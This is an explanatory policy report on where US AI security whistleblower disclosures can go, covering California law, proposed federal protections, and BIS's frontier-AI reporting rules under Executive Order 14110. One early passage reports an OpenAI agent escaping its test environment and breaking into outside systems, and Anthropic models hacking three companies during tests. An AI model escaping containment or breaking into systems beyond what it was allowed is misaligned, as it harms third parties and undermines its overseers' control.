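# Which US Agency Should Receive AI Security Disclosures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's Role in Frontier AI Reporting

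## What an AI security disclosure is, and where one can go today

An AI security disclosure is a report by an individual, usually an employee or contractor, of a security failure or serious danger at a company that develops artificial intelligence. It may describe a hole in the company's defences that would let a foreign government obtain a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. It may also describe a test result that managers have chosen not to act on, such as evidence that a new model can plan crippling cyberattacks. The United States has no settled office for receiving these disclosures. Several agencies do related work, state law partly covers such disclosures, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025.

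An engineer at an AI company who learns something the government ought to know has to decide whom to tell. Her safest option depends on whether the conduct she would report breaks a law, where she works, whether she is an employee or a contractor, and what agreements she has signed. In some cases, no option gives her both legal protection and a recipient equipped to act on the information.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers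 published what they knew, but disclosure law matters most when a developer stays silent and someone on its staff wants to speak up.

### Four kinds of report

"Reporting" can mean at least four things here, and a single event can lead to all of them. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights from a developer's servers and the theft causes damage. If a security engineer tells a government official about the theft, she makes an AI security disclosure. The developer may also have to tell the government. Anything a developer must or may file with a government is a company report, and a company report about one event, such as this theft, is an incident report. If the developer fires the engineer for her disclosure and she asks the authorities for her job back, she files a retaliation complaint.

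Even California, the state that has legislated most directly on AI incident reporting, sends reports from developers and employees to different offices. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if they see an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). An employee who wants to warn the state about a catastrophic risk goes to the Attorney General instead, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

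It helps to distinguish company reports from employee disclosures, because a company chooses what goes in its report, whereas an employee can reveal that the report was false or never filed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, therefore treat whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting as separate instruments. They value the first for bringing out information beyond what developers disclose, and the second for tracking harm once a model is in use.

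In a retaliation complaint, the question is instead whether the employer punished the worker for speaking up. Under most federal whistleblower statutes, she can take that complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, or sue in federal court, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The evidence is typical of employment disputes, such as who knew what before the dismissal, and the remedy is usually money or reinstatement. An investigator can decide the whole case without finding out whether the stolen weights are still circulating or the hole in the servers is still open, so another office has to do that. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would preserve this division. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean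 for Tech Workers*, explains that retaliation complaints would go to the Labor Department, while the disclosures themselves could go to a wide range of federal bodies. Congress could therefore pass the bill without settling which agency should act on the disclosures.

### What existing law protects

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, and Congress has legislated industry by industry. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railway workers who report safety violations, and the Food Safety Modernization Act does the same for people who process and transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers in general, but only when they file complaints with OSHA. No similar statute covers AI developers. Where no statute applies, courts in many states still forbid firings that violate clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law &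 AI warns that workers can seldom predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will apply that doctrine to their case.

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important protection now in force. The section, reproduced on FindLaw, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. The section also covers retaliation against an employee who the employer believes may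 disclose something. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins, and the employer faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to her. That penalty would not deter a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, though damages in a lawsuit might.

The section suits AI work poorly in places. It protects employees but not contractors, whom frontier developers often hire for safety evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It does not include journalists among the people an employee may tell. It also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and much of what is worth disclosing about a model could count as a trade secret.

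Federal law eases that last difficulty. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity to the part of the U.S. Code that opens with *Economic espionage*. An individual incurs no criminal or civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret if two conditions hold:

- she discloses it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney;
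- she does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

Contractors and consultants have this immunity too. An employer that fails to mention it in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues the person it failed to notify. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the material, and it does not by itself prevent an employer from firing someone. A Californian engineer must rely on section 1102.5 for protection against dismissal, and that section has an exception for trade secrets. It is unclear from the wording alone how far the exception would let her employer fire her for a disclosure that federal law makes immune.

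### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 and the trade secret immunity both require the engineer to point to an actual or suspected violation of law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), uses a hypothetical case to show how much this requirement can leave out. In it, a company trains a model that beats its rivals' latest releases. A routine internal test reveals that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The testers expect these attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent and publicly misstates the test results.

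Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law before a disaster occurs, though afterward a prosecutor might build a charge from a broadly worded criminal statute. They doubt that an employee who took the test results to an agency in confidence before a disaster would have any recourse if the company fired her. The same uncertainty affects whether the trade secret immunity would cover her, which matters because the test results may themselves be a trade secret.

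The false statements in this example arguably help the employee, because she might reasonably believe that they break a law against deceiving investors or consumers, and section 1102.5 requires only a reasonable belief. If the company had released the model without saying anything about the tests, she would have much less basis for that belief, although the danger would be the same. The gap in protection is therefore widest when a developer does something reckless that no law yet forbids, and AI has so few rules that this covers a lot of conduct. Since January 2026, SB 53 has narrowed the gap for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but only for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, far more than the tens of millions in the example.

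Some laws protect other workers more broadly. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar test for civil servants. A government scientist who finds a dangerous capability in a model can therefore warn of it with legal protection, while a company engineer in California who finds the same capability may have none.

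Legislators have a reason to hesitate before copying the Illinois rule for AI. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and an employee who published details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting warnings about dangers that break no law and, if developers fear for their secrets, limiting the protection to people who go to a designated office that can handle the information securely. Under that approach, Congress can protect more kinds of disclosure if there is a secure office to receive them.

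### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Contracts can silence people whom a statute would otherwise protect, and one such contract brought the subject to lawmakers. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for life and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

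Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity, promised to remove the language from its exit papers, and released former staff from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Its chief strategy officer apologised. Bullock and Arnold point out that none of this changed the law, and other developers remained free to propose similar terms. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but the prospect of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the company would probably lose.

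On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies, rather than Congress, for several changes, including a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that employees should use an adequate process first once it existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. The letter did not specify which regulators should receive these concerns, and in 2024 it would have been hard to name them.

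OpenAI whistleblowers took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. The SEC was a sensible choice because it has a rule against nondisclosure agreements that make no exception for reporting securities violations to it, and it has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. But while it had authority over the contracts, it had hardly any over the dangers they might conceal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter to the agency, and in August Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. That month two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, asked the company about its whistleblower protections to judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary",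 as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Where the engineer can go now

If the engineer believes her employer has broken a law, she can tell a manager or the agency that enforces that law. She can also consult a lawyer, and may share trade secrets with the lawyer for that purpose. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer callers to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

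A danger that breaks no law is harder to refer, because the hotline's staff may find no appropriate authority for it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General or to "a federal authority". But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

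Four federal bodies do work related to AI security disclosures. One of them, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls (the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country) and surveys companies in the defence industrial base.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including unreleased ones that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it access early (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its initials became CAISSI after another name change in 2026.

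The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian government offices and critical infrastructure operators defend their systems. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order also gave CISA a role in designing classified tests for frontier models.

The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

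## What a receiving agency must be able to do

The simplest way to find a standard for comparing these bodies is to follow a single disclosure through a government office. Suppose a security engineer at a frontier developer finds that an outside contractor's workers can copy the weights of an unreleased model. She sees no sign that anyone has done so, and no law forbids the arrangement. Her manager promises to tighten access after the launch, but she thinks that will be too late because the company could not undo a theft that happened before then.

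She has no violation to report, so section 1102.5 does not protect her, and SB 53 might protect her only if the theft threatened a catastrophe. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help her keep her job. As Bullock and Arnold explain, the bill covers disclosures of security vulnerabilities that could let foreign countries or other outsiders steal model weights, even if the employer has broken no law. But the contractor's workers would still have their access. An office has to receive her report safely, assess it and get it to someone who can close the hole.

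### Making contact

An engineer who wants to report the theft of a model first has to know that there is an office that receives such reports. The theft could concern export control officials, cybersecurity officials or the police, and she may not know which of them is responsible. The Institute for Law & AI considers a convenient default route for reports the main benefit of a formal reporting process.

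She then has to contact the office without her employer noticing. Her colleagues may monitor her work laptop and email account, so she can't safely use them. The office needs a phone line or an encrypted form that she can use from a private device, with instructions she can read before sending anything.

Those instructions should tell her what to leave out. A June 2024 policy proposal on dangerous AI capabilities offers an example. It borrows from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often report it privately so that others can repair it before it becomes public. AI companies, outside testers and whistleblowers would send evidence of dangerous capabilities to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to respond. Reports would omit a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which competitors would want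 and the clearinghouse would not need. The engineer likewise has to describe how the contractor's workers reach the weights and roughly what the model can do, but she does not have to send any of the weights.

Even a short report can amount to directions for stealing a model. An office that held such reports about every frontier developer would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. Security is therefore one of the four characteristics that the 2024 proposal requires of its clearinghouse, along with technical expertise, connectedness and impartiality.

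The Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2025 that the receiving agency would ideally have "preexisting experience with the secure processing of information related to AI security". It reasoned that a formal channel could ease companies' fears about their trade secrets and assure whistleblowers that their information would reach the body best equipped to handle it. The Institute added that if the Trump administration kept the Biden-era company reports in some form, the natural choice would be whichever agency collected them, which at the time was BIS.

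Experience with company reports is valuable but covers only part of the job. An agency that has handled them should know how to store developers' secrets, but it may have no practice at protecting a source from a company. A company that files a report gives its name, uses its own secure systems and has lawyers check the text. An engineer making a disclosure may give no name, has only her own phone, and is hiding from the company she describes.

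### Anonymity and proof

The office then has to decide whether to believe her. She could send a photo of her staff badge or a screenshot from an internal system to prove that she works at the company, but either could identify her if it leaked. An anonymous report would protect her better, but officials would find it harder to check, and a rival company could fake one to cause trouble.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies what happened to whistleblowers in other fields. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the disclosure. The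 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. Speaking up damaged the careers of between 43% and 57%, and at least four people received death threats. Beri and Baker give ranges because their sources did not settle every case. Only four whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

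These figures are not a reliable estimate of the engineer's own odds, because the sample contains only people whose disclosures succeeded and became well known. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it probably understates how many whistleblowers stay anonymous, since a named person makes a better news story. Retaliation may also be more common in cases that reach the news. Because everyone in the sample came forward, the study provides little evidence about people who kept quiet.

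Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. The case for this does not depend much on the exact percentages. A lawyer would suit the engineer well because he could confirm her identity, vouch for her to the office and relay questions between them. But she does not suspect a violation of law, so she could not rely on the federal trade secret immunity when talking to him or the office unless Congress extended it.

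Anonymity does not always protect the person reporting, either. If only five people at the company have looked at the contractor's permissions, the content of her report could identify her almost as surely as her name would. Anonymity could also delay her report. The 2024 proposal suggests giving trusted senders, such as developers and recognised experts, an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. An anonymous engineer would not have one, however urgent her report was.

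The Institute for Law & AI points to two transport safety laws as models for a reporting process. Under the railroad section of the U.S. Code, the secretaries of Transportation and Homeland Security may not name a railroad employee who has reported an alleged violation unless the employee consents in writing. The exception is a case that goes to the Attorney General for enforcement, in which the employee must get reasonable advance notice. The same section requires Homeland Security to create a process through which anyone can report railroad "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities". The trucking section has matching provisions.

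These laws let people report a weakness that breaks no rule, but the provision protecting reporters' names mentions only alleged violations. The law might therefore not clearly protect the identity of a railroad employee who reported an unguarded control room. If Congress copied this wording for AI, the engineer would be in the same position.

### Classification and triage

Someone at the office now has to decide how sensitive the report is and who may read it, which depends largely on the model. If the model is unremarkable, the report mainly concerns one company's trade secrets, which the government can withhold from public records requests. If the model can plan attacks on power grids, the report bears on national security, and officials may want to move it to classified systems. That would protect the information, but it could prevent the office from discussing the vulnerability with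 the developer's security team, who have to fix it and may not have clearances.

Some evidence is risky even to possess. A tester who prompts a model into producing nuclear weapons secrets could conceivably face criminal charges for receiving them, although the law on this is untested. Intake staff need to recognise such a case early and tell the person reporting it what not to send.

Triage, or deciding how urgently to act, is harder. CISA sorts software vulnerabilities into categories such as "track", "attend" and "act", based on factors such as technical impact and potential harm to the public. The 2024 proposal recommends a similar scheme for AI capabilities. For the engineer's report, the office would want to know how many people have access, whether the company's logs would show if someone copied the model, and how much damage a thief could do with it. Answering the last question requires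 someone who understands test results for frontier models.

The 2024 proposal notes that existing government hotlines, including CISA's, do not have AI experts on staff by default, and it recommends a separate unit for AI whistleblowers. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative and CARMA, a think tank on AI risk, published a best-practice guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). It sets a slightly lower standard, under which the agency must have technical AI expertise or "ready access" to it. Access to outside experts may be enough for a slow-moving problem, but they might be too late to stop the contractor's workers, who could copy the weights the same night. The U.S. Code sets a stricter standard for a trucking safety hotline, which must have people who know the federal safety rules on duty 24 hours a day. Officials may also use the hotline's credible reports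 to decide which trucking companies to audit first.

The 2024 proposal includes an estimate of what an AI clearinghouse would cost: about $8 million a year for 15 full-time staff to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. The volume rests on three sources of reports:

- five to ten leading companies, each testing its models roughly every quarter for several dangerous capabilities;
- whistleblowers and outside testers at those same companies, a small group;
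- independent members of the public, who might send many more reports but less credible ones.

The budget adapts figures for CISA's software vulnerability work from the president's 2025 budget. It allows $6 million for staff ($400,000 a person), $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for outreach and $200,000 for training.

These numbers are rough, and they describe an office that would deal mostly with company reports. The engineer's disclosure would take longer to handle than a routine test result, because the staff could not phone the company to check it. Still, the estimate allows for much closer attention than whistleblowers get at the SEC. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sort them. That is 500 or more tips per person, compared with fewer than 70 at the AI clearinghouse in its busiest year.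 Beri and Baker want an AI office to be better staffed than the SEC's, partly because people are less likely to send tips to an office that handles them badly.

### Getting the report to someone who can act

Suppose the office decides the report is urgent. The office can't change the contractor's permissions itself, but the developer can, perhaps within an hour. So an official has to call the developer, and the call could identify the engineer. If the official asks about one contractor's access to one model, the engineer's manager will remember who complained about it. The official might do better to request a review of all outside access to unreleased models, which would take longer but reveal less.

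The call will also go better if the two sides already know each other. This is part of connectedness, which the 2024 proposal uses to mean trusted relationships with AI companies, the agencies that defend against particular threats, and defenders outside government. If the same contractor worked for other developers, those relationships would also help the office warn those developers.

Other agencies may also need the report. Under the 2024 proposal, a lead agency would run a working group for each type of danger, and the clearinghouse could send a report to the whole group at once. The proposal's examples include groups for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and models that escape human control. A stolen model could concern several of these groups, depending on what it can do. If no agency was clearly responsible, the clearinghouse would coordinate the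 response until it found one that was. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

Officials need to settle these arrangements before the report arrives. Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that by default a government may have no clear chain of command for processing, securely sharing or acting on such information. Important warnings could then go unused. They were writing about California, but the warning applies at least as well to the federal government, where several agencies might each assume another was dealing with the problem.

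The developer in this example could still refuse to act, and the office could not punish it because it has broken no law. Officials could offer technical help, tell the company's senior managers what a thief could do with the model, or look into whether the contractor has links to a foreign government. The railroad and trucking laws require Homeland Security to consider each report and take "appropriate steps" to address any problems, but they let the department decide what those steps are. The reporting provisions also give it no new power over railroads or trucking companies. A similar duty for AI would stop an agency from ignoring the engineer, but it would not guarantee that the developer acted.

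### Reporting back

Meanwhile, the engineer does not know whether anyone has read her message. In 12 of the 17 cases where Beri and Baker could tell, the whistleblower had doubted that a report would lead to action. Ganz and Koch call this doubt the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. Beri and Baker's findings suggest that it is a serious obstacle, but not that it is the primary one, since they also found fear of retaliation in 13 cases and social pressures in 14.

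If she hears nothing, she may try someone else. Half of the whistleblowers in the study first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The engineer could go to a journalist next, and a news story might alert thieves before the company had fixed the vulnerability. Ganz and Koch take different positions in the two versions of their guide on whether the law should protect her if she goes public. In the web version, they support protection at least where there is imminent danger to public health and safety. In the PDF, they advise against protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

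Ganz and Koch recommend fixed deadlines for replies and cite the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Under American transport laws, Homeland Security must acknowledge a report "promptly", but only if the sender gives a name. It has no deadline for reviewing the report and no duty to tell the sender what it decided. By contrast, the Labor Department has 60 days to investigate a truck driver's complaint of retaliation for reporting a danger.

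Three months would be much too long for the engineer, whose information could become useless overnight. She needs a quick acknowledgement and a way to answer follow-up questions, such as a secure mailbox she can check without giving her name. The office may not be able to tell her exactly what the developer did, but it could tell her that it had taken up the matter.

To build trust more widely, Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish anonymised data on the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. For an AI office, annual totals would be safer than quarterly tables. There are only five to ten leading developers, so a quarterly table that listed a single disclosure about access to weights could help a company work out that one of its own employees had made it.

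### Power and independence

A developer will take a call about a contractor seriously if it comes from an agency that can fine the developer or restrict its exports. But companies may volunteer less to such an agency. The 2024 proposal describes it as an advantage if the receiving agency is not a regulator. It recommends assuring companies that they will not face regulatory liability for the test results they share, and penalizing those that fail to report or report inaccurately. These recommendations are compatible if the government punishes companies for concealment but not for what they honestly report, though companies would have to trust it to keep to that distinction.

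Companies' fears matter less for individual disclosures, because the engineer can send hers whether or not her employer trusts the agency. But she may have her own fears. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. If the engineer had approved the contractor's access, she might hesitate to write to an agency that could punish her. A separate intake office could reassure both her and the company, but it would need to be able to refer serious violations to an enforcement agency.

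An agency's power to punish also affects whether the engineer can receive a reward. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their tip. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more because they could be giving up lucrative careers. This would not help the engineer, because her employer has broken no law and there would be no penalty to share. She might come forward without a reward, since at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the study appeared to have some moral motive and only 27% a financial one. But few of them had access to a reward scheme, so the study can't show how many more people would come forward for money.

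Officials who test companies' models and talk to their engineers every week will understand a report faster than anyone else in government. But if they rely on the companies' goodwill for access to models, they may be reluctant to press a developer about a complaint from its own staff. The 2024 proposal calls for a clearinghouse whose funding and staffing arrangements protect it from undue outside influence. Ganz and Koch want independent fact-finders to oversee investigations.

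Staffing would make that independence hard to maintain. Many of the people best able to judge the engineer's report have worked at the leading developers, and Beri and Baker describe AI as a relatively tight-knit industry. The official who opens her message might once have worked with her manager. A recusal rule would address the conflict of interest, but in an office of 15 people it might also exclude the only person on duty who understood what she had found.

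## How frontier developers reported to BIS under President Biden

For about a year, the federal government asked frontier developers for much of the information that the engineer in the last section wanted to report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies working on the most powerful models to describe their protections for the weights and the results of their safety tests. BIS sent a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, before BIS had finished the rule. Lawyers later proposed BIS as a receiving agency because of these company reports.

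### What the order required

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups. The first was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. They also had to be good, or easily modified to become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

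These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's measurement and standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not separately require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for one of these abilities had nothing to report about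 it.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, which could include a cloud company that trained no models itself. They had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. Officials could use this information to work out where someone might train a very large model, even if the developer had not yet told them about it.

The engineer's problem, that a contractor's workers could copy the weights, falls under the second item on the list. An honest account of how the company protected its weights should have mentioned it. But the company would have written that account, and if her manager had left the contractor out, BIS would have had little chance of noticing.

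### How the power reached BIS

Biden used an existing statute to require frontier developers to report to BIS: the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 705 of the Act (in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that this power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

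The section also requires a competent official to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry before the government uses the power. The government must also first make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.

The president seldom uses the power himself. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) required the Secretary of Commerce to analyse whether industry could support the national defence. It also delegated the president's powers under title VII of the Act, which includes section 705, to the heads of agencies with duties under the order, and allowed them to delegate those powers further. The Department of Commerce's internal order *Under Secretary for Industry and Security* delegates them to the official of that title, who heads BIS.

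A 2012 copy of Commerce's internal order still cites a 1994 executive order that an Obama executive order had replaced. This probably makes no difference, since Obama's order left other existing delegations in force unless they conflicted with it.

The subpoena power is less clear. Obama's order expressly delegates it for several purposes, such as prioritising defence contracts and expanding production, but does not list industry analyses. The list follows the word "include", so it may not be complete, and BIS's own regulations provide for subpoenas. A company that refused to answer a survey could have raised this issue in court, but it would have risked prosecution for wilfully failing to comply.

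The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025, Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). As worded, Section 705 extends the power to obtain information for two years after the Act expires.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed it at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a think tank. She said that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data (quoted in Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Institute for Law & AI working paper, 2024). A single survey could not keep the department informed about every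 new model. BIS later called it a "pilot survey" (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, BIS press release, 2024).

BIS gave its fullest official account of the survey in its September 2024 proposal for permanent reporting (Federal Register, 2024). It wrote that the survey had gone to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not name them or say how many there were. The list was probably short, since BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. BIS also noted that all or virtually all models then in use were below the threshold for models, so much of what the companies reported may have concerned their plans.

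The notice does not reproduce the questions either. BIS said the survey collected the information section 4.2(a) called for, so the questions presumably covered training, weights, red-team results and clusters. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues found no public details of the reporting requirements beyond the order itself and a few statements by Commerce officials.

The companies had to answer BIS's questions under its survey regulations, *15 CFR Part 702*. A company that gives totals when BIS asks for specifics has not complied, and a company cannot refuse to answer because it has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier. BIS may excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter in AI because a well-funded start-up can grow quickly. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to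 enforce it. Anyone convicted of wilfully failing to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term is the stronger deterrent, since the fine is trivial for a frontier developer.

BIS received answers to the survey, since its September notice said it had "collected information" that way. It did not report how many companies had replied, what they had said, or whether any answer had led officials to act on a security weakness. Confidentiality rules explain much of what it left out. The survey therefore shows that BIS could make developers report, but it offers no public evidence of how well BIS understood the reports or what it did with them.

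### Which models and clusters the proposed rule covered

The September notice proposed adding a section 702.7 to the survey regulations. BIS announced it on 9 September 2024, and it appeared in the Federal Register two days later. The proposed section never took effect. In July 2026, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or nonprofits, and whether they had to report would have depended on computing power.

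Biden's order set interim thresholds and required Commerce to update them. BIS kept the main threshold for models but changed the test for clusters.

| | Interim test in the 2023 order | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
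| Cluster's peak speed for AI training | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Cluster's internal network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's location | One data centre | No condition |

The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals 100 exaflops, the unit used in the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

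Suppose a company has a cluster of 20,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which was typical of a high-end chip in 2024. The cluster's peak speed is 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the cluster threshold, so the company does not have to report the cluster.

Whether it has to report a training run depends on how many operations the run actually uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

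8 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 operations

That total is below the reporting threshold for a model. If the company extends the run to 150 days, the total rises to about 1.04 × 10^26. The company must then report the run, although the cluster is still too small to report.

Suppose a richer company buys 120,000 of the same chips and connects them with a 400 Gbit/s network. Their combined peak speed is 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, so the cluster is reportable as soon as the company acquires it, even if the chips sit idle. At an average of 40% of peak speed, a training run would pass 10^26 operations after about 24 days.

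The changes to the cluster test could affect whether a cluster was covered. If the second company used a 200 Gbit/s network in one data centre, its cluster would meet the order's interim test but not the proposed rule's. If it split the chips across two data centres with a fast enough connection, only the proposed rule would cover the cluster. Dropping the single-site condition closed a loophole for companies that could split a cluster between buildings.

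BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, the step that makes up most of a neural network's computation, counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have put the 150-day run at about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. Chip makers sometimes advertise higher speeds for calculations that can skip zeros, a technique known as sparsity. BIS excluded these speeds from the cluster test.

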